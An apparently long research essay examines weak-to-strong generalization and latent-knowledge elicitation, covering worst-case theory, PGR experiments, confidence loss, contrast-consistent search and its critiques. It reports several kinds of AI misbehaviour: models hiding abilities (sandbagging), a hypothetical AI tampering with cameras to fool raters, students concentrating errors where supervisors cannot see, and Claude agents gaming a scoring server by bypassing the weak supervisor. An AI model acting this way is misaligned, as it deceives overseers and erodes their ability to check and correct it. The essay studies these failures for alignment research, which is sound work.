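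These results are evidence that a student which holds back cannot ignore weak training, but they don't establish that weak labels would recover everything it knows. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models follow a simple rule about when to hide an ability, and that the ability may be unusually salient because they had just trained the models in it. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model which underperforms in pursuit of its own goals could be harder to correct. It could also be easier to catch if it reasoned openly about what it was doing. Their tasks also had clear right answers, so they could tell when training had worked. On a task that nobody can check, a student that has recovered half of its hidden ability might look the same as one that has recovered all of it.

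### Worst cases in alignment and in algorithm theory

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, argues for worst-case reasoning without claiming that the worst case is likely. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes looking for a training method where nobody can tell a plausible story of how it leads to egregious misalignment, meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a method, tries to think of such a story, and changes or abandons the method if he finds one.

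In one of Christiano's stories, an AI chooses plans by predicting what cameras will record and how highly people will rate the recordings. Because it understands the world better than the raters do, it finds a plan to tamper with the cameras and show people false footage that they will like. Christiano thinks something like this is fairly likely eventually, but far from certain.

Christiano's reasons for focusing on worst cases are mostly practical. It is often quicker to think of one way a method could fail than to predict how it will behave in general, and simple, extreme cases are easier to analyse. A method that holds up against many different failure stories also has a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet describe. Christiano puts the chance of finding a method that passes his test at 25% to 50%. If the search fails, he expects it to identify simple situations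 in which misalignment seems unavoidable. He also thinks there may be an even chance that theory will produce no more big insights and only empirical work will matter, so he wants people to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

Christiano's worst case is narrower than the one in the basic lower bound because he discards stories that contradict what we know about the world. He dropped one in which an AI simulates physics in complete detail, since the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate, though he kept a less extreme version. By the same standard, we could discard the possibility that race conditions are harmless and the reviewer is wrong about some other 3% of changes. We would still have to keep the possibility that a student learns to predict the reviewer's opinion, because it contradicts nothing we know.

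Roughgarden's best-known example against worst-case analysis is the simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in the 1940s for linear programming, the problem of optimising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The method routinely solves problems with millions of variables, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The ellipsoid method has a much better worst-case guarantee but is much slower in practice, so anyone who chose between the two by their guarantees would choose the wrong one. Similarly, anyone who chose a student's strategy by the basic lower bound would have it copy the supervisor, although students in OpenAI's experiments usually did better by departing from her labels.

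The comparison is limited because someone who runs the simplex method on a bad problem notices that it is slow and can try something else. There is no such warning when a student confidently approves code with a race condition.

Roughgarden recommends keeping guarantees but basing them on a stated property of real inputs that makes them easier than the worst case. His main example is a computer with a small, fast memory that must decide what to discard when the memory is full. For every fixed rule there is a sequence of requests on which it fails every time, so worst-case analysis can't distinguish good rules from bad ones. But real programs tend to return to data they have used recently. Suppose any n requests in a row involve at most about √n different items, and the memory holds 10,000 items. A theorem by Albers and colleagues then guarantees that the rule of discarding the least recently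 used item fails on at most 1% of requests in the long run.

The positive theorems about weak-to-strong generalization likewise assume a helpful property, either expansion or the student's inability to express the supervisor's errors. Roughgarden adds that someone must then argue that real inputs have the property, either by measuring it on representative examples or by modelling how the inputs arise. Engineers can record memory requests and count how often they repeat, but nobody can measure expansion on a superhuman task without correct labels.

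Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, warns that assuming a convenient input distribution can encourage algorithms that are brittle and too closely fitted to it, though he accepts that a good average-case result can make an algorithm's success plausible even when nobody takes the distribution literally. He therefore favours models in which the input is partly adversarial and partly random. In smoothed analysis, for instance, an adversary chooses the input, which is then slightly altered at random. This helps explain the success of the simplex method, because the random changes disrupt the contrived problems on which it is slow.

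A consistent blind spot is much harder to disrupt. Randomly flipping 5% of the reviewer's labels would still leave her labels on race conditions wrong 95% of the time, and a student that can recognize race conditions would still learn to approve code containing them. A more useful mixed model might let an adversary choose the reviewer's blind spot from a list of known human biases and leave her other mistakes to chance. The strength of its guarantees would depend on how complete the list was.

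Christiano and Roughgarden disagree less than their slogans suggest. In the discussion under his post, Christiano compares egregious misalignment to a malicious file that takes over a computer when someone unzips it. He thinks well-written software should prevent this in every case, but he sees no similar reason to expect that engineers could design a bridge that stays up even in the worst case. Roughgarden exempts security from his criticism, and Christiano treats alignment much like a security problem. The important question for both is whether something is searching for the failure. Careless reviewers aren't searching for it, but a developer who trains a model to earn a student's approval starts such a search, and a student that hides what it knows may be conducting one.

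### What an impossibility theorem can refute

A single counterexample that satisfies a guarantee's assumptions is enough to refute it. It is therefore false that a student must beat its supervisor whenever the supervisor is wrong on at most 3% of inputs, even if exceptions are rare in practice. A developer who wants a guarantee needs a further assumption about the supervisor's errors and some reason to believe that assumption.

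The expected result also depends on how likely the bad cases are, which a worst-case theorem doesn't specify. In Li and Cai's two worlds, the student's squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one and 3 lower in the other. If the two worlds are equally likely, the student reduces the error by 1 on average, and it still reduces the expected error as long as the probability of the unfavourable world is below 75%. Relying on the student can therefore be a good bet even though the theorem rules out a guarantee. The bet looks worse if squared error greatly understates the harm in the unfavourable world, or if optimization makes unfavourable cases more common.

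A research programme is harder to refute, because its members can respond to a theorem by adding assumptions. The lower bounds rule out one version of weak-to-strong research, in which developers measure how often supervisors are wrong and infer from that number alone that students will improve. They do not rule out research into where people err, what students learn most readily and how training can expose hidden knowledge. That research would face a serious problem if every assumption strong enough to avoid the lower bounds turned out to be false, or impossible to check on the tasks that matter. Christiano would count a general argument of this kind as a partial success, since it could identify the facts about the world that any working method would have to rely on.

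## Experiments with weak models as supervisors

The 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was GPT-4, and the smallest was pretrained with about a ten-millionth as much compute. All the models had the same general design and pretraining data, so the researchers could pair models of almost any two sizes and see how the results changed with the size gap.

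Most of the tasks came from 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned these into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would score 50%. They also used chess puzzles, in which a model had to find the best first move. The last task was reward modelling, in which a model reads a conversation and two possible replies and predicts which one a person preferred. Developers use such predictions as the reward when they train chatbots, so this task is the closest to how alignment is done in practice.

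For each task, the supervisor learned from correct labels on half of the data and then labelled the other half for the student. In chess, the weak label was a single move. In the other tasks it was a probability, so the student could also learn how sure the supervisor was.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped most | PGR with that method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss | Nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and largest student, up from about 0.25 |
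| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap was small | Bootstrapping | Higher, especially for larger students |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the conversations | Higher by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. PGR rose with student size on the language datasets, but in chess it fell as the student grew and the supervisor stayed the same. Anyone extrapolating to superhuman models therefore has to choose which trend to follow. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language and reward-modelling results as an open question.

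The poor result on reward modelling is discouraging for a method meant to replace human feedback. The task is also unusual because its correct answers are the choices human raters made. A student with a PGR of 1 would have recovered the raters' judgement, including any mistakes, from a weaker model, but would not have surpassed the raters.

PGR can also be positive when training made the model worse. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same model did before fine-tuning. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the strong model solves 35% before training and 30% after training on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is 60%. The PGR is 0.25, even though the developer would have done better not to train the model.

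Bootstrapping replaces one large gap between supervisor and student with several small ones. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the final student. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models in chess, where small gaps had worked much better than large ones. The method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where a larger gap hadn't lowered the PGR. This weakens the hope that each generation of AI systems could align the next, because smaller gaps help only where a large gap lowers the PGR.

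For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without telling it which replies people preferred. They hoped this would make the relevant features more salient. This step and stopping training at the best moment together raised the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that moment required correct labels. The replies themselves may also have helped, since some could have come from people or stronger models.

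### How the confidence loss works

The confidence loss trains the student towards a mixture of the weak label and the student's own rounded answer. In each batch of questions, the loss rounds the highest half of the student's probabilities of "yes" to 1 and the rest to 0, however high or low they are. The table shows an invented batch of four questions, with a weight of 0.75 on the student's own answer.

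| Student's probability of "yes" | Rounded answer | Weak label | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.825 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

On the first question, the supervisor leans towards "no", but the target stays high, so the student can keep its answer. On the third, both models lean towards "yes", but the target is 0.2 because the student was more confident about two other questions.

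The rule works because Burns and colleagues had balanced the datasets, so about half of the correct answers were "yes". This gives the student information about the correct labels that nobody would have on a new task. They report that the balancing usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings. For unbalanced tasks, they suggest estimating the share of each answer from the supervisor's labels. With the code reviewer who misses race conditions, her missed faults would then distort the student's training targets. If 2,000 of 10,000 changes are faulty and she rejects 1,700, the rule would round only 1,700 of the student's answers to "faulty". Even if the student rated every faulty change as more likely to be faulty than every sound one, the targets for 300 faulty changes would be "sound".

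Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with plain fine-tuning, and on some datasets the loss didn't help or made results worse. Where it worked, the students agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few settings, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on. When the gap between the models was large, the loss also made early stopping less important. Using correct labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop raised PGR by only about 5 percentage points, compared with about 15 under plain fine-tuning.

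Other ways of using confidence helped less. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident in helped when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

### Evidence of imitation

A student that is always right agrees with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. If they agree more often than that, they must share some mistakes. For example, if the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 10%, so the student repeats at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

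Burns and colleagues found that students trained with plain fine-tuning agreed with their supervisors at consistently high rates, often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. This held for all three kinds of task and every model size, so even students that beat their supervisors were copying some of the supervisors' errors. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, and on the language tasks the drop was clearest on questions the supervisor got wrong.

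In reward modelling, students much larger than their supervisors became more accurate and then less accurate, well before they had seen all the training data once. Overfitting usually comes from memorising repeated examples, but these students hadn't yet seen any example twice, so they must have learned a pattern in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new conversations. Students closer in size to their supervisors typically became more accurate throughout training.

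The largest students agreed least with their supervisors' errors, yet they also lost the most accuracy during training. These findings can both be true if a large student quickly becomes much more accurate than its supervisor and then loses part of that lead, while a small student never gains as large a lead.

The PGR also varied greatly depending on which questions had wrong labels, even when the sets of labels were equally accurate. Burns and colleagues placed the errors at random, on the longest questions, on the questions the ceiling model was least sure about, or on those it answered correctly with the most confidence. The last placement is a mild form of adversarial label noise, since whoever places the errors knows what the student can do.

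### Differences from supervision by people

Burns and colleagues name two main differences between their experiments and the real problem, and both could have made the results too optimistic.

Human errors may be easier to imitate than those of small models, and the gains almost disappeared when the researchers made the supervisor's errors trivial to imitate. Nobody knows where real human supervision falls between that extreme and the main experiments. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues propose having schoolchildren of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models to see whether the results are similar.

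The students' pretraining data may also have contained the answers, since it probably included online discussions of simple science questions. The largest models often did about as well with five worked examples in the prompt as with full fine-tuning, which suggests that the knowledge was easy to elicit. Knowledge that no human has would not appear in human writing, and if a model acquired it in some other way, it might be harder to elicit.

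An experiment with images partly resolves the second worry. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were classifiers built on DINO, a family of models trained on unlabeled images. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of test images. The larger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. The smaller student recovered more of its own gap, with a PGR of 0.58, but was less accurate, at 60.7%. So a student can gain from weak labels even if it has never seen the correct ones. But people invented the categories in this experiment, and superhuman knowledge might not fall into such convenient groups.

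People may also be unable to label the hardest tasks at all. Burns and colleagues therefore trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. The models improved on average, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On the hardest puzzles they did about as well as before training or slightly worse, so accurate supervision on easy puzzles did not remove the need for some supervision on hard ones.

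The size of the gap between supervisor and student is one difference that favours the strategy. Burns and colleagues suggest that the gap for the moderately superhuman model in their plan might be no more than four orders of magnitude of effective compute, and their experiments covered gaps of up to seven. But the experiments did not test the plan's assumptions that pretrained models have no long-term goals of their own and that the elicited concepts will withstand whatever optimization developers apply to them.

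### Newer models, unfamiliar data and better labels

Later researchers have reproduced the basic effect with other models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues trained 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the same language tasks, using the confidence loss. The supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, the students 82.5% after training and the ceiling models 86.3%. Those averages give a PGR of 0.46.

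Weak supervision has remained difficult on preference data. Wen and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, both from the Qwen family, and tested them on chat preferences, mathematics and code. The student was much newer than the GPT-4-family models of 2023, yet most of the older methods recovered only about a fifth of the performance gap. On chat preferences, the human researchers spent a week tuning four of these methods, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap.

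The students in these experiments usually trained on the same kind of data that the supervisor had learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead had supervisors learn from one kind of data and label another. The student then rarely recovered as much of the gap as before. In tests on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs altered by effects such as blur and fog, the student did worse than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 kinds of alteration. People supervising superhuman tasks would be in a similar position, because they learned to judge code by reading human code and would be labelling code of a kind they had never seen. The results show that students can do worse than their supervisors in practice as well as in theory, but the failure rate isn't a forecast for language models, since the tests were on images and the paper proposes a more robust method.

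One response is to use weak labels only where the strong model needs them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question. The classifier has to learn from questions with known answers and then work on questions without them. The paper tested this by training the classifier only on a set of science questions and applying it to other tasks, including reading comprehension and mathematics. It transferred to some degree across subjects and levels of difficulty. It is less clear how the method would perform when the strong model is confidently wrong, because it would then discard a weak label that might have been right.

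Some methods give the strong model more than the weak model's labels. Somerstep and colleagues describe a line of work that measures how alignment training changed a weak model and applies a similar change to a strong one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trains the strong model on the weak model's failed attempts at a task as well as its successes. According to the paper's discussion of limitations, the strong model can inherit misalignment if the weak model is explicitly misaligned. The paper didn't test how easily someone could exploit this, because there was no suitable dataset of malicious human labels.

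Another response is to help the supervisor. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two auxiliary models debate whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. After several rounds, the weak model reads their final explanations and chooses a label, and the strong student trains on the labels as usual. The debate is meant to reduce errors in the labels.

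*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested how much such help depends on the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI system supplies the feedback. The experimenters weakened a judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. They compared training with one argument, with an opponent's reply added, and with a further turn for the first debater. Each extra turn made the judge's verdicts more reliable during training and the trained model more accurate. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the third turn made no difference.

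This is encouraging for weak supervisors, but after a debate of one argument and one reply, the weakened judge was still much less reliable than the normal judge. The evidence that extra turns help is tentative, according to the paper.

### Similar models and shared mistakes

If a student gains by being wrong about different things from its supervisor, pairs with similar errors should gain less. Goel and colleagues tested this with a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect from unrelated models with the same accuracy:

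CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, CAPA is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, and they share mistakes on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer, and on questions with several options it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

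Across the 12 pairs and 15 tasks, students that were more similar to their supervisors at the start gained less from training (correlation −0.85). Much of this came from differences in accuracy between the models. When Goel and colleagues controlled for those differences, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant. They note that they haven't shown that similarity causes the smaller gains. Showing that would require making a model less similar to another without changing how capable it is.

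Goel and colleagues also divided the test questions according to whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right. The students answered 71.9% of the questions that only the ceiling model got right correctly, which fits the idea that weak labels elicit what the strong model knows. They also answered 42.2% correctly where only the supervisor was right, which Goel and colleagues take as knowledge passing from the weak model to the strong one. Some of these correct answers may be due to chance, since two training runs of the same model rarely make exactly the same mistakes, so a student can be right where the ceiling model happened to be wrong.

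If the transfer is real, a student could exceed the strong ceiling. A model that correctly answered every question that either the supervisor or the ceiling model got right would average 89.2% on these tasks, which is a PGR of 1.41 by the usual formula.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Worryingly, more capable models made more similar mistakes, beyond what their accuracy would explain. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

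This can be consistent with the finding that larger students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors, because Burns and colleagues compared models of very different sizes, while Goel and colleagues compared models of about the same ability. The trend therefore matters most for plans in which each model supervises one only slightly better than itself, since those pairs are the most likely to share blind spots.

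Similarity also affects how a model grades another's answers. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark free-form answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Using a different model as the judge doesn't prevent this bias if the two models make the same kinds of mistake.

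### Students that fail where the supervisor is unsure

A student could also concentrate its failures where the supervisor can't see them. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) called this weak-to-strong deception and looked for it in students with two conflicting objectives.

A weak model taught a stronger one to prefer harmless replies. The researchers then trained the strong model again with a second objective that conflicted with the first. In one version, they directly rewarded it whenever it made a harmful prediction. In another, they also trained it to prefer helpful replies, which sometimes conflict with harmless ones. The second objective caused the strong model to make errors on some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. The deception score is the share of these new errors on questions that the strong model could answer confidently but the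 weak model couldn't.

In the first experiments, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the smallest supervisor. The scores rose as the gap between the models grew. Part of this rise is automatic, because a more capable student confidently knows more answers that its supervisor doesn't, so more of any new errors will fall on those questions. In the case that Yang and colleagues examined most closely, the score rose faster than the share of such questions. They conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

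A simpler explanation is that the supervisor's labels constrain the student only weakly where the supervisor is unsure, because those labels are close to 50% or often wrong. A second objective will change the student's answers most easily on those questions, even if the student has no representation of what its supervisor knows. This would also explain why the problem persisted when Yang and colleagues kept only the labels that were both correct and confident. That filtering removes the supervisor's errors, but it leaves the student with no labels on the questions the supervisor is unsure about.

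Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in a test without a second objective, where they couldn't separate deception from the effect of bad labels. Calling the result "deception" therefore overstates what the experiments establish. Whatever the cause, when objectives conflict, the damage can fall disproportionately where the supervisor is least able to notice it. Putting an intermediate model between the weak and strong models reduced this only somewhat.

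### Automated search for better methods

The AI agents that reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Wen and colleagues gave them a computing environment, a shared forum and a server that scored their students' predictions. The agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Several of their methods are versions of ideas that human researchers had already tried. One, which reached 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and combines that estimate with the strong model's own view. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, the weak label favours B, and the method estimates that the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such questions. The chance that A is better is then

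(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61,

so the student trains towards A in spite of the label. After each round of training, the method uses the improved student to revise its estimates. Other methods selected training examples whose labels fitted the strong model's internal representations, or began with the labels about which the supervisor was most confident.

The researchers then tried the two best methods on the mathematics and coding tests, changing only their settings. According to Anthropic, the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much poorer for code.

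According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' most effective method failed to give a clear gain on the production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The full account by Wen and colleagues attributes this result to the method that had scored 0.78, so the most effective method may still be untested at that scale.

The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and use their test-set scores to guide their search, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. Some agents also raised their scores by bypassing the weak supervisor in ways nobody had foreseen. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Some of the shortcuts also worked on the separate test data meant to expose overfitting, because that data contained the same patterns. A high score on new data is therefore weaker evidence of a sound method than it seems.

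A deeper limitation for superhuman supervision is that the agents learned at every step of the search from a PGR score, which can only be calculated with correct labels. The labels were hidden from the agents but still strongly influenced the choice of method. No such score would exist for a task that nobody can check. A method found on checkable tasks might carry over to uncheckable ones, but the coding results make that uncertain even between tasks with known answers. In a further report, which Anthropic released in August 2026, Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures such as deception, so that work also depended on having something to measure.

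### Averages and worst cases

These experiments are good evidence for an average-case claim about the tasks and models they tested. When a small pretrained model supervises a larger one on an ordinary language task, the larger model will usually outperform it. This is evidence against reading the worst-case theorems as predictions. The supervisors' labels alone were compatible with some sets of correct answers on which the students would have failed, but in most of the datasets the actual correct answers were not among them.

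The claim doesn't automatically extend to superhuman tasks, because the 22 datasets don't come from a collection that includes such tasks. Researchers chose tasks with known answers, so people could already judge them. Adding a hundred more datasets of the same kind would make the average more precise but no more relevant to superhuman tasks.

Even a nearly perfect PGR leaves room for a complete failure on a rare and important kind of case. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions. The supervisor gets 2,000 wrong, including all 45 that involve one dangerous fault, and the ceiling model gets 500 others wrong. A student that repeats the ceiling model's 500 errors and also misses all 45 dangerous cases makes 545 errors. Its PGR is

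(2,000 − 545) / (2,000 − 500) = 0.97.

The student has closed almost the whole gap but has learned nothing about the one fault that its supervisor always misses. Averaging over tasks can also hide failures. Burns and colleagues report the median PGR across the language datasets, which barely changes if a method does harm on a few of them.

The test questions also came from the same source as the training questions, and nobody selected them to fool the student. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of their reward models. They leave to future work whether a student with a high PGR remains accurate when a second model trains against it.

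Failures on eleven kinds of altered photograph are enough to refute the claim that a stronger student always improves on its supervisor, no matter how many other pairs did well. Successes can support a guarantee only by supporting its assumptions, for instance by showing that students cannot reproduce the errors of a certain kind of supervisor. There is some evidence that this holds for supervisors that are small pretrained models, but these experiments provide none that it holds for people, who wrote most of the text the students were trained on.

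## Whether truth is a feature that models readily pick out

A language model trained on much text about race conditions has probably learned how they affect programs and that reviewers often miss them. When it is then trained on labels from a code reviewer who never notices race conditions, weak-to-strong generalization works only if this training draws on what the model learned about code, not on what it learned about reviewers.

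Models may readily pick out truth because they learn to represent whatever helps them predict text. Knowing whether a passage is true helps, since a writer who has been right so far will probably be right in the next sentence too. In their 2022 paper on latent knowledge, Burns and colleagues add that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other features in a model are likely to behave like that. The strongest hope is that a superhuman model will represent whether a statement is true even when no human knows, and will do so simply enough that people can find the representation with little or no supervision.

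The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, gives a more general reason for optimism. A tree contains far more detail than anyone could track, but a short summary of its species, size and position is enough to predict most of its effects on things some distance away. According to the hypothesis, much of the world can be summarized this way, and very different learners will converge on roughly the same summaries, so a capable model's concepts would largely match ours. "Race condition" is a good candidate for such a concept because it explains many otherwise puzzling crashes. But "what programmers believe" is also a good candidate, because it is compact and predicts a lot of what programmers write. The hypothesis therefore makes it more likely that a model has the concept its supervisors intend, but gives no reason to expect that training will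 pick that concept over the supervisors' opinions.

The hope that models readily pick out truth combines four claims, and some can be true without the others. A model represents race conditions if its activations, the numbers it computes while reading, contain information about whether a code change has one. People can decode that information if a simple classifier trained on correct labels can extract it. Race conditions are salient if training with few or no labels picks them out before other differences between changes. Finally, training favors the truth over the supervisor's opinion if a student learns to reject changes with race conditions even though the reviewer's labels mark them as acceptable. Weak-to-strong generalization needs the last claim, but most of the evidence concerns the first three.

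### Why opinion could be easier to learn than truth

In the diamond-in-the-vault example, training on error-free labels could produce either the direct translator, which reports the information the AI system has, or the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues considered several other factors that might determine which one results, and for each factor they looked for a plausible case in which it would select the simulator.

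A preference for simplicity seems to favour the translator when the system's concepts resemble ours. The simulator has to contain a whole human understanding of the world, including how people draw conclusions from what they see, while the translator needs only a rule for each concept it reports. If the system keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator can tell whether the diamond is in the vault by checking the points inside the vault. The less the system's concepts resemble ours, the longer these rules become. Suppose simulating a person takes 10,000 lines of code, while translation takes 500 lines if the system represents the world as solid objects, 5,000 if it uses molecules and 50,000 if it uses quantum fields. A preference for short programs would then select the translator for solid objects and molecules, but the simulator for fields. Christiano and colleagues don't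 consider this example from physics very realistic. They worry more about messier mismatches between the system's concepts and ours, because people can't recognise much of the computation inside large language models.

Christiano and colleagues have more hope for a penalty on computation. The system has already computed what is happening in the vault, so the translator can look up the answer, while the simulator has to work out what a person would conclude. This advantage disappears if the training questions are easy enough for the simulator to answer with little computation, but they leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of harder questions would preserve it.

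Another proposal is to favour reporters that rely on early stages of the system's computation. The system has to compute that someone has taken the diamond before it can compute what the camera will show afterwards, so a reporter that reads only the early stages should detect the theft itself. The counterexample is a robber who first makes the camera permanently show an untouched diamond, then steals the real one only if nobody will find out. Here the system can predict what people will believe before it can predict whether there will be a theft.

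*ELK prize results*, also from the Alignment Research Center, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are more variable, for instance because they depend more on the system's internal state. The simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. It randomly picks a situation that a person watching the camera would consider possible and answers as if it were real. Its answers vary widely but contain only what the person could have guessed.

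Pretraining on human writing makes simulation easier to learn, because the model doesn't have to build a simulator from scratch. It may also make translation easier, because the model learned many of its concepts from human language. If a model represents truth as a single direction in its activations, a weighted sum of those activations is enough to report it, and hardly any simulator could be simpler. But a simulator would also need only a weighted sum if the model represents human opinion as a direction too. In such a model, we can't tell from simplicity alone which reporter is easier to learn, but experiments on its activations can help.

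### Searching for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues used the logical structure of truth to design a method called contrast-consistent search. The method writes out each yes-or-no question in a set with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records a language model's activations on each version. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". The method removes most of this difference by subtracting each set's average from its activations.

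It then fits a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version, the probe minimises the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The loss has two terms, neither of which uses the correct answer. The first, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term, for confidence, is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

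A probe that detects falsehood can do as well on this loss as one that detects truth. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which uses correct answers to decide whether the probe detects truth or falsehood. They also describe a way to decide this without labels, using statements joined by "and".

They tested the method with six language models on ten datasets, each split evenly between two answers. One model had trained on nine of the datasets, so they left it out of the averages. Across the other five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, and adjusting the results so that each answer came up half the time, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The method closed about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and training the probe.

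Several results suggest that the feature the search found is salient. The search often worked with little data, sometimes with a single pair of statements. A probe fitted to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes fitted to each dataset separately, so the feature can't be specific to one task. Burns and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use consistency. It takes the top principal component, the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, and it was right 70.1% of the time.

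They then tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of each prompt. This had little effect on most models. When UnifiedQA was asked directly, however, its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the search's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that the model still represented the right answers internally while its output imitated the wrong ones. But correctly answered questions in the same place had a similar effect, so the extra text may just have disrupted the model's output.

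The 83.7% result shows that people can decode something close to truth from these models, and the search shows that this feature is fairly salient on these datasets. Neither result shows whether the feature is truth or informed human opinion, because people know the answers to all the test questions. A probe that detected what a well-informed person would say would have scored just as well.

### Other features that pass the same test

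Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the logical structure used by contrast-consistent search isn't unique to truth. Questions can be sorted into two groups by any property, such as whether they contain an even number of letters. If h is 1 for questions in one group and 0 for those in the other, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency term of (h − h)² = 0. Its confidence term is also zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. A probe that detects even numbers of letters therefore achieves the lowest possible loss.

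A second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to give any other set of answers without changing its loss. The change replaces each of the probe's probabilities p with 1 − p on the questions where its answers differ from the new ones. The probabilities then miss adding up to 1 by as much as before and are just as confident, so the loss stays the same. This requires a slightly corrected version of the confidence term, since the original favours low probabilities. A probe that gives the true answers therefore has the same loss as some probe with completely different answers.

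In 2021, Christiano and colleagues similarly suspected that a dishonest reporter could pass any set of consistency checks, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth.

The theorems have the same limitation as the lower bounds for weak supervision. They show that misleading probes exist, but not that a weighted sum of activations can express them or that a search will find them. For example, a model's activations may have no direction that represents the number of letters in a question. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added other features to the prompts to see which ones the search would pick out.

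In the simplest experiment, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read film reviews, and the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", assigned at random to half the prompts each. The unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The method based on the top principal component and a standard clustering method both separated "Banana" from "Shed" well. Results from contrast-consistent search varied with its random starting point, but many runs separated the two words perfectly.

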